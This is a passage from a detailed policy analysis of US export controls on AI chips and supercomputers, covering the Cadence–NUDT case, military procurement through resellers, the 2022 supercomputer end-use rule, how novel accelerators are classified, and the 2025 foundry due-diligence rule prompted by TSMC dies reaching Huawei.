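Ryan Fedasiuk of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has given the most direct reply to the substitution argument. In a 2022 interview, he pointed out that China was already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in semiconductors and said he had no idea what a stronger push would look like. This is persuasive about government money but less so about customers. A computing centre that can buy Intel chips has little reason to put up with immature domestic ones. If it loses access to Intel, a domestic designer gains a buyer and the experience of serving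 it.

China still depended on US technology after it began using its own processors. Phytium designs chips but has no factory, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* cites reports that Phytium used US design tools for chips in a military supercomputer that models hypersonic flight. Using Chinese processors had partly shifted the dependence from finished processors to the software and foundries needed to make them, which export controls can also cover.

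Novel accelerators may be easier to replace than an H200 because many of them, like the Peking and Zhejiang chips, don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Denying a listed laboratory an American novel accelerator therefore probably sets it back less than denying it an H200, at least where Chinese researchers already have a comparable design.

### Cadence and the customer with two names

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells electronic design automation tools, the software and hardware engineers use to design chips and simulate them before manufacture. Since 2002 its Chinese subsidiary had supplied Central South CAD Center (CSCC), another name for NUDT. BIS did not add that name to the university's entry until June 2022.

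Between September 2015 and September 2020 the subsidiary made 56 sales and loans to CSCC, worth $45.3 million. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the items were hardware, software and ready-made chip designs that were either EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. An ordinary Chinese chip company could have bought them without a licence. The transactions required a licence only because the buyer was CSCC, which makes the case a close parallel to a sale of unlisted accelerators.

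The evidence of Cadence's knowledge was unusually strong. The US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that the company's export control officer emailed staff on the day of the listing to say that sales to NUDT would now need licences. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". A 2016 presentation covered the listing and the suspected nuclear simulations. Employees installed equipment on the university's campus, and in 2019 one of them had a weekly email reissued without its reference to the People's Liberation Army.

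Staff in China kept this from the company's compliance personnel. Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence’s $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks* notes that Cadence had only one export control officer, while some employees earned commissions on sales. Checking the customer's address might have exposed the arrangement, since the street in Cadence's database did not exist and its name closely resembled that of a real street on the NUDT campus.

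Cadence's US lawyers discovered the connection in September 2020, after a change to the military end-use rules led them to examine customers more closely. They froze the account. Cadence then agreed to let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, although employees knew the two were closely linked, and transferred software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021. Phytium was not yet on the Entity List, but BIS still treated the transfer as a violation because Cadence had reason to know the original exports were illegal.

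In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy, subject to a judge's approval. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) sets three years of probation and a criminal penalty of $117.8 million, consisting of a $72.5 million fine and $45.3 million in forfeiture. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) announced the civil penalty. The two agencies credited part of each payment against the other, leaving a total of just over $140 million, about three times the value of the goods. Silicon Graphics had paid less than $1.2 million over its Russian sale and other violations. Cadence's penalty was much larger, but it came almost ten years after the first illegal shipment.

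The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* presents the case as a response to members of Congress who had criticised BIS for not using its full definition of knowledge. BIS alleges in its order that the subsidiary had reason to know who the customer was, "or awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence". That wording comes close to treating carelessness as knowledge. But the emails showed much more than carelessness, and because Cadence settled, no court had to decide whether the weaker standard would have been enough.

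BIS also brought three charges that did not allege knowledge. Gaps in Cadence's systems had let Huawei, the Chinese foundry SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron download software after they were listed, even though Cadence had cut them off as customers and most of the files were unusable without licence keys. Strict liability applies to exports to a customer listed by name, just as it does to exports of a listed chip.

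### Purchases through unlisted resellers

Cadence's staff dealt with NUDT in person, but a US chipmaker may never deal with the military customer. For *Silicon Twist* (2022), CSET searched 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all US-designed. All the contracts went to Chinese intermediaries. CSET also looked for contracts for Chinese-designed AI chips and found none.

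Probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence. Most were graphics processors, which the control list did not then restrict, and none of the seven suppliers was on the Entity List or the list of military end users. The rule on military end users also didn't apply to chips made abroad and shipped from there, even if an American company had designed them.

Ninety-seven chips are too few to matter much militarily, and the sample excludes everything the army bought in secret. The study is good evidence that the army could get chips through unlisted suppliers, but it offers little evidence of how many it got that way.

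Lin and Strumpf examined the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which had been on the Entity List for a quarter of a century. Procurement documents showed that the academy had obtained US-designed chips from resellers in China at least a dozen times since 2020. The reporters also found at least 34 of its research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American semiconductors. Outside experts judged that at least seven of those papers described work relevant to maintaining nuclear weapons.

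Many of the chips were consumer products, and versions of some were on sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Nvidia told Lin and Strumpf that no company could track where every personal computer ends up. The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023) points out that a gaming card in the academy's research used the same silicon as one of Nvidia's data-centre products. A reseller that knowingly passes such a card to a listed laboratory breaks US law if the card is subject to the EAR, but US officials can do little to a small Chinese trader except add it to the Entity List too. Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation expert who reviewed the papers for the Journal, wanted to stop distributors from selling the technology when they don't know the end user.

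CSET recommended controls on the technical characteristics of chips, so that a licence requirement would no longer depend on identifying the military buyer. BIS introduced country-wide chip thresholds a few months later, in October 2022. McGuire (2025), a former State Department official, likewise argued to Congress that measures against named organisations cannot keep pace on their own in controlling chipmaking equipment.

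Later procurement records suggest that buyers in China also get around these thresholds. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Nvidia's A100, which the 2022 thresholds cover, appears in 177 of them. NUDT awarded the largest contract in the study, worth about $55 million, for a computing cluster. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and a record that names a chip doesn't prove delivery. The study also reports failed tenders and supplier shortages, which suggests that the controls made buying harder without ending it.

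*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick at CSET, reports hundreds of military requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced US-designed hardware, both controlled and uncontrolled. They caution that public documents cannot show how much of it the military uses. Many of the requests they reviewed call for domestic technology.

Performance thresholds would not have covered everything the nuclear academy wanted. The most powerful chips in a tender it issued in November 2020 were four Nvidia V100s, which each perform up to 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives each chip a TPP of 2,000 and, with a die of 815 square millimetres, a performance density of about 2.5. The V100 is still outside 3A090, so the Entity List remains the more important control for this buyer.

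A listing may work better for novel accelerators than it did for the academy's graphics cards. Nvidia sells gaming cards by the million through distributors. A start-up that sells optical boards in batches of forty often has to install them and teach the customer to program them, so its engineers are likely to learn where the boards are, as Cadence's engineers did.

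## October 2022: the supercomputer end-use rule

The Entity List restricts only the supercomputing centres that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has named, so an unlisted centre could order the same parts for the same kind of machine. On 7 October 2022, BIS released a rule that also restricts supplies based on the machine they are for, whoever owns it. Among its reasons, BIS cited China's effort to build exascale supercomputers, military modernisation (including weapons of mass destruction) and human rights abuses. The rule is best known for creating 3A090, but its supercomputer control applies to chips too weak for that entry.

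### Items, activities and places

The supercomputer end-use control is in paragraph (a)(1) of section 744.23 of the EAR. The July 2026 text, reproduced in the eCFR's *Control Policy*, covers only hardware in certain control-list entries.

| Entry | Broad contents | As a chip | As a computer, board or part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A001 | More strictly controlled electronic components | Yes | No |
| 3A991 | Ordinary processors and other components outside 3A001 | Yes | No |
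| 4A003 | Faster digital computers | No | Yes |
| 4A004 | Certain unconventional computers | No | Yes |
| 4A994 | Other computers and boards | Yes | Yes |
| 5A002, 5A004, 5A992 | Hardware with encryption or code-breaking functions | Yes | Yes |

The paragraph omits 3A090 because its chips need a licence for China anyway. It also omits EAR99 goods, software and technology. The paragraph matters in practice because it covers 3A991 and 4A994, which include much ordinary computing hardware that a seller can normally ship to China without a licence.

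An item in one of these entries needs a licence if it is for the development, production, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of a supercomputer. A replacement processor for a working supercomputer is therefore covered, just like the original. The rule also covers items that will go into a supercomputer's components or equipment, so a chipmaker can't avoid it by selling to a server manufacturer instead of the computing centre.

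The rule applies only if the supercomputer is in, or destined for, Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, regardless of the buyer's address. It covers a sale to a Singapore company that assembles machines for a centre in Shenzhen, but not a sale to a Chinese company for a supercomputer in Malaysia.

Finally, the seller must have knowledge, in the EAR's broad sense, of the destination and use. BIS can replace this condition with an "is informed" notice, which can cover any item subject to the EAR, so BIS could require a licence for an EAR99 accelerator that the paragraph does not otherwise cover.

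No licence exception applies to the supercomputer rule, so a seller supplying a supercomputer has to apply for a licence. The rule on military end users, by contrast, keeps an exception for certain government shipments. Officials normally presume denial when the buyer is Chinese. They presume approval if the end user has its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country and has no majority owner from Macau or a D:5 country. An example is a German carmaker that runs crash simulations in Shanghai.

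Licence applications get case-by-case review if a foreign-made product performs the same function and does not need a licence under the section. This could help sellers of novel accelerators, because Chinese laboratories already make several kinds of unconventional chips. However, "the same function" is vague, so an official could accept any chip that multiplies matrices or insist on one with similar speed and energy use.

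In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the review policy for the H200, with conditions such as independent testing in the United States and a cap on volume. There is no similar relaxation for supercomputer parts. On a literal reading, an H200 that its maker classifies only under 3A090 could get case-by-case review for a Chinese supercomputer, while a much weaker optical chip in 3A991 would face a presumption of denial for the same machine. Case-by-case review doesn't mean approval, and BIS may not have intended this odd difference.

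### Classifying a novel chip

Whether the paragraph covers a novel accelerator usually depends on whether the chip belongs in 3A991 or is EAR99. BIS made 3A991 much more likely by adding paragraph p to that entry, with effect from 21 October 2022 according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). As the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* sets it out, 3A991.p covers integrated circuits not specified elsewhere that have either of these properties:

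- a processing performance of 8 TOPS (trillion operations per second) or more
- a total transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second or more, in both directions together, to or from chips other than volatile memory.

This measure is TPP without the bit length, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. That suits analog and optical hardware, whose effective bit length is hard to state. The threshold is very low. A chip that performs 8 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 64, while 3A090 starts at 1,600. Many recent smartphones contain neural processors that perform more than 8 trillion operations per second.

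For sales to China, 3A991.p mainly brings lower-performance AI chips under the end-use and end-user rules that name 3A991. The October 2022 rule also added 4A994.l, which covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such chips, as Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* explains. A company that sells its accelerator on a circuit board would therefore check its product against 4A994.

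Designers of analog chips could argue that 3A090 does not cover their products because it requires a "digital processing unit". That argument is weaker for 3A991.p, which applies to integrated circuits in general and counts all "processing units". Its notes name neural processors and in-memory processors as examples. An analog chip can still fall outside 3A991.p if nobody can express its work as multiply-accumulates.

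Makers classify their own products and don't have to publish the result, though they can ask BIS for a formal classification. Public classifications of optical, analog and spiking AI chips are hard to find, so it is easier to infer a classification from the control list entries than to find out how the makers classified their chips.

Lightmatter's optical processor is the simplest to classify. Its performance of 65.5 TOPS is eight times the threshold, so it belongs in 3A991.p unless a stricter entry describes it. An optical computer built from separate lenses, light modulators and cameras is harder to classify, because it is not an integrated circuit and so falls outside 3A991.p.

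The classification of the Peking solver would be uncertain if a US company made it. The solver has no obvious multiply-accumulate rate, and its array is probably too small to reach 8 TOPS. Other parts of 3A991 could still apply, such as those covering microprocessors with a clock above 25 megahertz and 8-bit analog-to-digital converters that produce more than 200 million samples per second. Analog accelerators often contain both kinds of circuit, but a small processor or converter inside a larger chip does not obviously determine how to classify the whole chip.

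In a simple spiking chip, a neuron adds a stored weight to its total whenever a pulse arrives, without multiplying anything. On a literal count, the chip therefore performs no multiply-accumulates, however many neurons it simulates. It could still fall under 3A991.p if its links to other chips are fast enough, although spiking designs usually send little data.

An older entry, 4A004, may matter more for some of this hardware. It covers "neural computers" and "optical computers" without any performance threshold, and its items need a licence for China whatever the buyer intends. The definitions are narrow, however, and an optical computer must have logic elements based on directly coupled optical devices, which probably excludes Lightmatter's mixture of optical multiplication and digital electronics. A neural computer imitates neurons and can adjust the strength and number of its connections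 in response to earlier data. That could describe a spiking chip that learns while it runs, so a US company with such a chip would be wise to ask BIS before treating it as EAR99.

3A991.f covers custom chips with more than 144 terminals or very fast gates if their function, or the control status of the equipment they will go into, is unknown to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that makes a complex chip for a secretive designer may therefore have to classify it under 3A991 because it can't tell what the chip is for.

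### How large a supercomputer must be

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a maximum theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. The maximum space would hold 400 racks measuring 4 × 4 × 6.5 feet each, on 6,400 square feet of floor. The space can include empty floor between racks and more than one storey.

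The end-use rule contains its own parametric test, which applies to the whole machine instead of the chip. This deals with machines like TianHe-2, whose individual chips were modest. It also means a seller who knows the buyer, the address and the purpose may still not know whether the rule applies.

The threshold is not especially high by current standards. Sunway TaihuLight, a 2016 machine in Wuxi, meets the definition with a theoretical peak of about 125 petaflops. Nvidia lists the H200's peak as 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them would also meet it. The H20 is very slow at 64 bits, but it performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so roughly 4,500 of them reach the 32-bit threshold of 200 petaflops. The definition can therefore cover an AI cluster made entirely of chips below the 3A090 thresholds.

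The supercomputer definition works badly for accelerators that use low-precision arithmetic. It counts only 64-bit and 32-bit floating-point operations, so a chip that performs only 8-bit arithmetic adds nothing to the total. BIS did count low-precision operations in 3A090, which was part of the same rule.

The limit on space leaves another gap. A centre that spreads 100 petaflops evenly over twice the permitted volume has only about 50 petaflops in any space within the limit. Longer cables would slow the machine and the building would cost more, so few centres would spread out just to help their suppliers. But a centre with bulky hardware might do so without intending to avoid the rule.

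### A cluster of 10,000 optical accelerators

Suppose a computing centre in China installs 10,000 optical accelerators, each of which performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Each accelerator has a TPP of 800, half the lowest threshold in 3A090. The centre also installs 2,000 conventional host processors, which feed data to the accelerators and each perform 5 trillion 64-bit operations per second.

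The accelerators together perform a billion billion operations per second, but none at 64 or 32 bits. Only the hosts count:

2,000 × 5 teraflops = 10 petaflops

The machine is far below 100 petaflops, so it does not meet the rule's definition of a supercomputer. If the centre installs 20,000 hosts instead, they supply exactly 100 petaflops, and the machine meets the definition provided the hosts fit in the permitted space.

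| | 2,000 hosts | 20,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit capacity | 10 petaflops | 100 petaflops |
| Supercomputer | No | Yes |
| Licence for accelerators in 3A991 | No | Yes |
| Licence for EAR99 accelerators | No | No |

The accelerators are the same in both columns. If they are integrated circuits and their operations are multiply-accumulates, their performance is more than twelve times the 8 TOPS threshold in 3A991.p, so the EAR99 row applies only to a design that falls outside that entry for some other reason. BIS could also require a licence for EAR99 accelerators by sending a notice, and the Entity List would apply if the centre were on it.

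The smaller machine is not by itself a serious failure of the rule, because its accelerators have a combined TPP of 8 million, about the same as 500 H200s, which would not make a supercomputer either. At three times the size, about 1,500 H200s would meet the definition, but 30,000 optical accelerators with the same combined TPP would count for nothing toward it, and their 6,000 hosts would supply only 30 petaflops. Even this comparison overstates the optical machine's capability, because equal TPP doesn't mean equal performance in training a large model.

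Some of the accelerators' capacity arguably counts, because programmers can build long multiplications from short ones, as they already do on digital AI chips. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, or three 8-bit pieces, so multiplying two such numbers takes up to nine 8-bit multiplications. On that basis, the 10,000 accelerators would supply at most about 110 petaflops at 32 bits. The 2,000 hosts might add 20, leaving the machine well short of the 200-petaflop threshold, but doubling the number of accelerators would take it over. The definition does not specify whether "maximum theoretical compute capacity" includes arithmetic of this kind, and optical chips may be too noisy to do it accurately.

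### What the seller can find out

A company that sells all 10,000 accelerators knows that its customer is building something large. To know whether it is a supercomputer, the company also needs the size of the machine room and the number and speed of the host processors, which another firm may supply. The seller of the host processors can tell more easily, from a single order for one site, because 20,000 processors at 5 teraflops each reach the threshold on their own. If the centre buys them from five suppliers, no supplier can tell from its own sales.

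Engineers who install the accelerators will probably learn much of this, since they have to connect the boards to the hosts and plan the cooling, but a distributor that ships boxed cards will not.

The seller's knowledge can also change over time. If the centre starts with 2,000 hosts and nobody has reason to expect more, the accelerators need no licence under this rule. If it expands to 20,000 a year later, the earlier shipments remain lawful, but a replacement accelerator in 3A991 needs a licence once the seller knows about the expansion. If the seller had known of a written plan for the larger machine at the time of the first order, that order would also have needed a licence, because the seller would have known that its products were going into the development of a supercomputer.

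A sensible seller would ask the customer for the planned 64-bit and 32-bit capacity of the whole system and the space it will occupy. BIS's red-flag guidance would then apply to the customer's answer or refusal to answer.

### Chips made outside the United States

The calculation so far assumes that the accelerators are subject to the EAR. If a foreign company makes them abroad, one of two foreign direct product rules may bring them under US law. Both are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on the scope of the EAR. Neither is limited to foreign-made chips in particular control-list entries, so an EAR99 chip can meet both, but the two rules have very different consequences for its seller.

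The supercomputer rule applies when a chip meets the usual test of US technology, software or plant equipment and there is knowledge that it will go into a supercomputer in China or Macau, or into a part for one. Many chip factories outside the United States meet the first condition because they depend on US machines. The rule does not cover other D:5 countries, although section 744.23 covers them for goods already subject to the EAR.

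If these conditions hold, the chip becomes subject to the EAR, but whether it needs a licence still depends on the entries listed in section 744.23. An accelerator made in Taiwan and classified under 3A991 needs a licence for use in a Chinese supercomputer. An EAR99 accelerator from the same factory is also subject to the EAR but needs no licence under that section. Readers can easily miss this if they read only the foreign direct product rule, which seems to cover every chip.

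The other rule applies to organisations whose Entity List entries carry a "footnote 4". In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security added this footnote to the entries of 28 organisations in China, which widened the controls on foreign-made items for them. The manufacturing test is almost the same as in the supercomputer rule, but there is no test of the computer's size. An item that meets the manufacturing test is covered if the seller knows that a footnote 4 organisation is a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser or end user. The rule also covers chips that will go into parts or equipment that such an organisation makes, buys or orders.

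This rule can require a licence for an EAR99 chip. Once the foreign chip is subject to the EAR, the licence requirement in the organisation's Entity List entry applies. For supercomputing organisations such as NUDT, that requirement covers all items subject to the EAR. A supplier would therefore need a licence to send NUDT the optical accelerator from Taiwan, even if the university wanted only one board for a small experiment.

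A foreign seller may not know whether its chip comes from the specified US technology or equipment. BIS offers a model certificate in which a supplier can state that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to a destination or user covered by one of these rules. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not consider it a complete check. BIS can also notify a company that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR under these rules and needs a licence. Neither rule covers a chip made without the specified US technology and equipment, so they might not cover photonic chips if Chinese factories learn to make them with domestic tools.

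### Chip factories and companies abroad

Some controls in section 744.23 apply only to listed items, but paragraph (a)(2) covers any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, if the seller knows that someone will use it to develop or produce chips at an advanced chip factory in Macau or a D:5 country. An EAR99 optical accelerator for inspecting wafers at such a factory needs a licence, but the same accelerator might not need one for use in a supercomputer.

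This control also has technical thresholds, but they apply to what the factory makes. Covered products include logic chips with non-planar transistors or a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and certain dense working memory. A factory that makes only planar 22-nanometre chips such as Darwin 3 is not covered. Assembly, testing and packaging do not count as production if they leave the chip's technology level unchanged, so equipment that only attaches an optical chip to its electronic controller would often be outside this control.

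The two controls treat a supplier's lack of knowledge in opposite ways. Paragraph (a)(2) requires a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category of the control list even when the supplier knows that a Chinese factory produces chips but not whether it makes advanced ones. By contrast, a supplier of optical accelerators who cannot find out how many hosts a computing centre has can generally ship them.

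BIS could write a similar rule for clusters of unknown size. If the rule applied to everything in 3A991.p, it would cover a very large number of consumer chips, so it would need a minimum quantity or some other way to exclude ordinary trade. A minimum would encourage buyers to split their orders. The factory rule avoids most of this difficulty because few people buy an etching machine for anything other than making chips.

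Paragraph (a)(3), by contrast, covers sales to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, even when the goods go to many other countries. But it applies only to specified entries, including the less powerful class of AI chips in 3A090.b and the high-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c. It would not require a licence for a Chinese cloud company to install 30,000 optical accelerators in Malaysia if they were in 3A991. The supercomputer paragraph would not apply either, however many hosts the company added, because the machine would be outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

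## 2023 to January 2025: due diligence by chip foundries

A chip foundry usually knows even less about the finished machine than a seller of accelerators does, because it manufactures another company's design and often ships bare dies, the small pieces of silicon that a packaging company later connects and encloses. But the foundry is the exporter, and because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, relies on US equipment, the EAR can cover any chip it makes that meets the description in 3A090.

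BIS at first gave foundries warning signs to help them recognise controlled chips. After dies that TSMC had made for another customer were found in Huawei's AI processors, BIS told foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip was controlled until a party BIS trusted had confirmed that it was not.

### Red Flag 19 and the listings of October 2023

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the chip thresholds in October 2023, it also added red flags for foundries. Red Flag 19 applied to orders for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or for computers or components containing such chips. HBM is a stack of memory dies mounted close to the processor that lets an AI chip read a model's parameters quickly. BIS said this combination made it highly likely that the order needed a licence, whatever performance the customer claimed. The foundry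 then had to resolve the flag or take the matter to BIS.

The figure of 50 billion transistors was only a warning sign. A chip with more could still be uncontrolled, and one with far fewer could meet the criteria of 3A090.

BIS also added 13 Chinese organisations that develop AI chips to the Entity List, including the designers Biren and Moore Threads. Their entries carried footnote 4, so a foundry in Taiwan that used US equipment needed a licence to make chips for them, whatever the chips' performance.

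These measures worked if the foundry knew either the chip's real performance or the customer behind the order. A customer willing to lie about both could get past them.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a key computing die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. In a letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) states that TSMC made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which ordered them in 2023 and 2024 as if they were its own. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

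The committee puts the order at roughly $500 million worth of wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry makes dies, and the number of dies in the millions. Both figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis and are not official counts. They are consistent with each other, since $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers at an assumed $10,000 each, and those would yield three million dies if each wafer had 60 usable ones.

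TSMC knew the manufacturing process, the die size, the number of wafers and the customer's name, but it depended largely on what Sophgo said about the chip's performance and final user. TSMC also had the design file. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, such a file may not help, because contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential information, and working out a chip's performance from its layout is difficult even with permission.

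Descriptions of Sophgo differ. The committee calls it Huawei's front company, and a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) refers to an "intermediary shell entity". A pure shell would probably have shown some of the standard red flags, such as having no business history. But Sophgo was a working chip company, so a large order for an AI die fit its business, and an ordinary customer check could easily have found nothing wrong.

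It isn't publicly known what TSMC's staff suspected, but this may not matter much for a civil penalty, because liability for listed chips is strict. The Senate letter cites a Reuters report from April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The law caps a civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, so wafers worth $500 million could lead to a penalty of up to about $1 billion. In August 2026 the House committee still described that penalty as "potential". It added that TSMC had cut ties with other customers over similar concerns.

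The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted sooner against the customer, Sophgo. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced on 15 January 2025 that Sophgo and 15 other organisations were joining the Entity List, 14 of the 16 in China and two in Singapore. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* quotes the official grounds, which include supplying Chinese public security bodies and posing "a risk of diversion to Huawei". The listing stopped a customer that researchers had already exposed, and BIS issued a new rule for foundries on the same day to catch others like it.

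### What a foundry can verify

In the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the 3A090 thresholds, so Red Flag 19 did not help foundries identify those chips. The H200's processor has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, or roughly 200 per billion transistors. At that rate, a chip would need only about 24 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 4800 and eight billion to reach 1600.

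A customer could also order a die just below the limit from the foundry and hire an OSAT to build it into a package that exceeded the 3A090 thresholds. The die would not look unusual to the foundry, and the OSAT would have no reason to know what the customer had told the foundry.

BIS therefore chose facts that the manufacturers could check for themselves, unlike the designer's stated performance. A foundry knows its process node (the generation of manufacturing technology) because it runs the process, and it can find out the transistor count of the finished package by asking the OSAT.

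Node and transistor count don't measure performance, however. A recent phone processor can contain almost 20 billion transistors and still be of little use for training a large model. The count is an even poorer guide to the performance of analog hardware, where one small memory cell can do a multiplication that takes a digital chip hundreds of transistors. BIS accepted a cruder measure because a dishonest customer would find it harder to falsify.

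### The presumption

The rule applies to "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", which are logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. The definition has no minimum size or speed, so it includes tiny controllers as well as data-centre processors.

A foundry or OSAT that wants to export or re-export such a chip, or transfer it within a country, must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centres. Without the presumption about data centres, a customer could avoid 3A090.a for any chip with a TPP below 4800 by telling the foundry that the chip was for cameras.

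If nobody overcomes the presumption, the foundry must follow every licence requirement for 3A090.a. A note in the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing refers foundries to the presumption, so it also affects whether US law covers a chip made in Taiwan. Unlike a seller under the knowledge-based rules, a foundry that cannot find out what a chip does must treat it as controlled.

The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs. A distributor that later sells the same chip classifies it by its actual performance. The presumption also does not cover finished computers classified under certain separate control list entries, so in practice it matters mostly when a foundry sends chips to their designer or to a packaging company.

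The original rule gave three ways to overcome it.

| Route | Who vouches for the chip | What they state |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | An approved or authorised designer | TPP and performance density are below 3A090.a |
| Foundry | The foundry, if it packages the chip outside Macau and Country Group D:5 | Transistor count is below the limit |
| OSAT | An approved OSAT that packages the chip | Transistor count is below the limit |

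An approved designer has passed a review by the End-User Review Committee, the government body that also decides on the Entity List. The committee considers the company's compliance record, its ability to prevent diversion and its relationships with US and foreign companies, among other things. Applicants must agree to inspections by US officials. BIS named 33 approved designers and 24 approved OSATs when it issued the rule. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join either list.

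An authorised designer does not need to pass such a review, but it must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which consist of Wassenaar Arrangement members and other close US partners. Neither the company nor its ultimate parent may be based in Macau or a D:5 country, and the company must agree to give the foundry information for BIS. BIS reasoned that companies in these places would be less likely to misstate what their chips can do. It also noted that these places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most trade could continue without a licence.

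This is the weakest part of the original design. BIS had concluded that foundries could not rely on a designer's description of its own chip, but it let them do so if the designer was based in certain countries. A Chinese company such as Sophgo could not have qualified, but a company set up in Taiwan or Europe on Huawei's behalf might have if it hid its owner well enough to satisfy the foundry.

### How the transistor limits work

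A foundry or approved OSAT can overcome the presumption if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises over time for packages without HBM.

| Export completed in | Limit without HBM | Limit with HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 35 billion | 30 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion, read literally | 30 billion |
| 2029 or later | 40 billion | 30 billion |

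The figure for 2028 is odd because the rule sets a limit of 35 billion for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for 2029 onwards, but does not mention 2028. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to apply in both 2027 and 2028.

The limit applies to the total for all advanced logic dies in the package, so a customer gains nothing by splitting one large processor into two smaller ones. Memory dies and planar dies from older processes don't count. For each die, the foundry can use a simple estimate:

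approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

If a process can fit 140 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 200 mm² die has an approximated count of 28 billion transistors, and a 300 mm² die has 42 billion. This usually overstates the real number, because few designs pack transistors as tightly as the process allows. In a borderline case, the foundry may run standard software on the layout file to get a closer estimate.

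A transistor count below the limit removes the presumption, but the chip can still fall under 3A090.a. For example, a data-centre chip with 20 billion transistors and the same performance per transistor as the H200's processor would have a TPP of about 4,000 and a performance density well above 5.92, which would place it in 3A090.a. The foundry could truthfully attest to 20 billion transistors, and the chip would still need a licence wherever 3A090.a requires one. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would be an advanced AI chip, which seems optimistic for chips designed to stay below it.

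The text also contains two errors. Read literally, one paragraph requires foundries to presume that packages with fewer than 30 billion transistors are controlled, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in its explanation to packages exceeding that limit. The original table of licence requirements applied the worldwide control to all of 3A090 "except 3A090.a", the chips the control was meant to cover. In February 2025 BIS corrected the table but reprinted the paragraph unchanged.

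### Reports and customer checks

A foundry must report to BIS every quarter if it makes chips that fall under 3A090.a, or are presumed to, for an authorised designer. The first report was due by 31 May 2025. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, the product names and the quantity sold. The foundry doesn't have to report sales to designers that are also on the approved list. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, and they serve a far larger number of designers and packagers.

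The report must include a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Some concern signs that the company exists mainly on paper, such as the lack of a website or public records that contradict its stated size. Others cover whether it shares an address with a military facility, whether its technical leaders also work for an organisation on a US screening list, and whether it is paying more than the market price. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain counts as a red flag.

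The form is better suited to finding shell companies than to catching a real designer that passes its chips on to others. One of its more useful questions for a case like Sophgo's is whether the quantity ordered fits the size of the company. Sophgo's order was large, but a foundry used to serving fast-growing AI companies might not have found it suspicious. Quarterly reports could help because BIS can compare a designer's purchases with intelligence that the foundry doesn't have. But a report may arrive three or four months after the chips have left the foundry.

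### Three chips under the original rule

Suppose an unknown company in Singapore orders a digital chip on a 5-nanometre process. The chip is meant for analysing video in shops, and its TPP of 1,200 is too low for 3A090. Its die measures 300 square millimetres and has an approximated transistor count of 42 billion.

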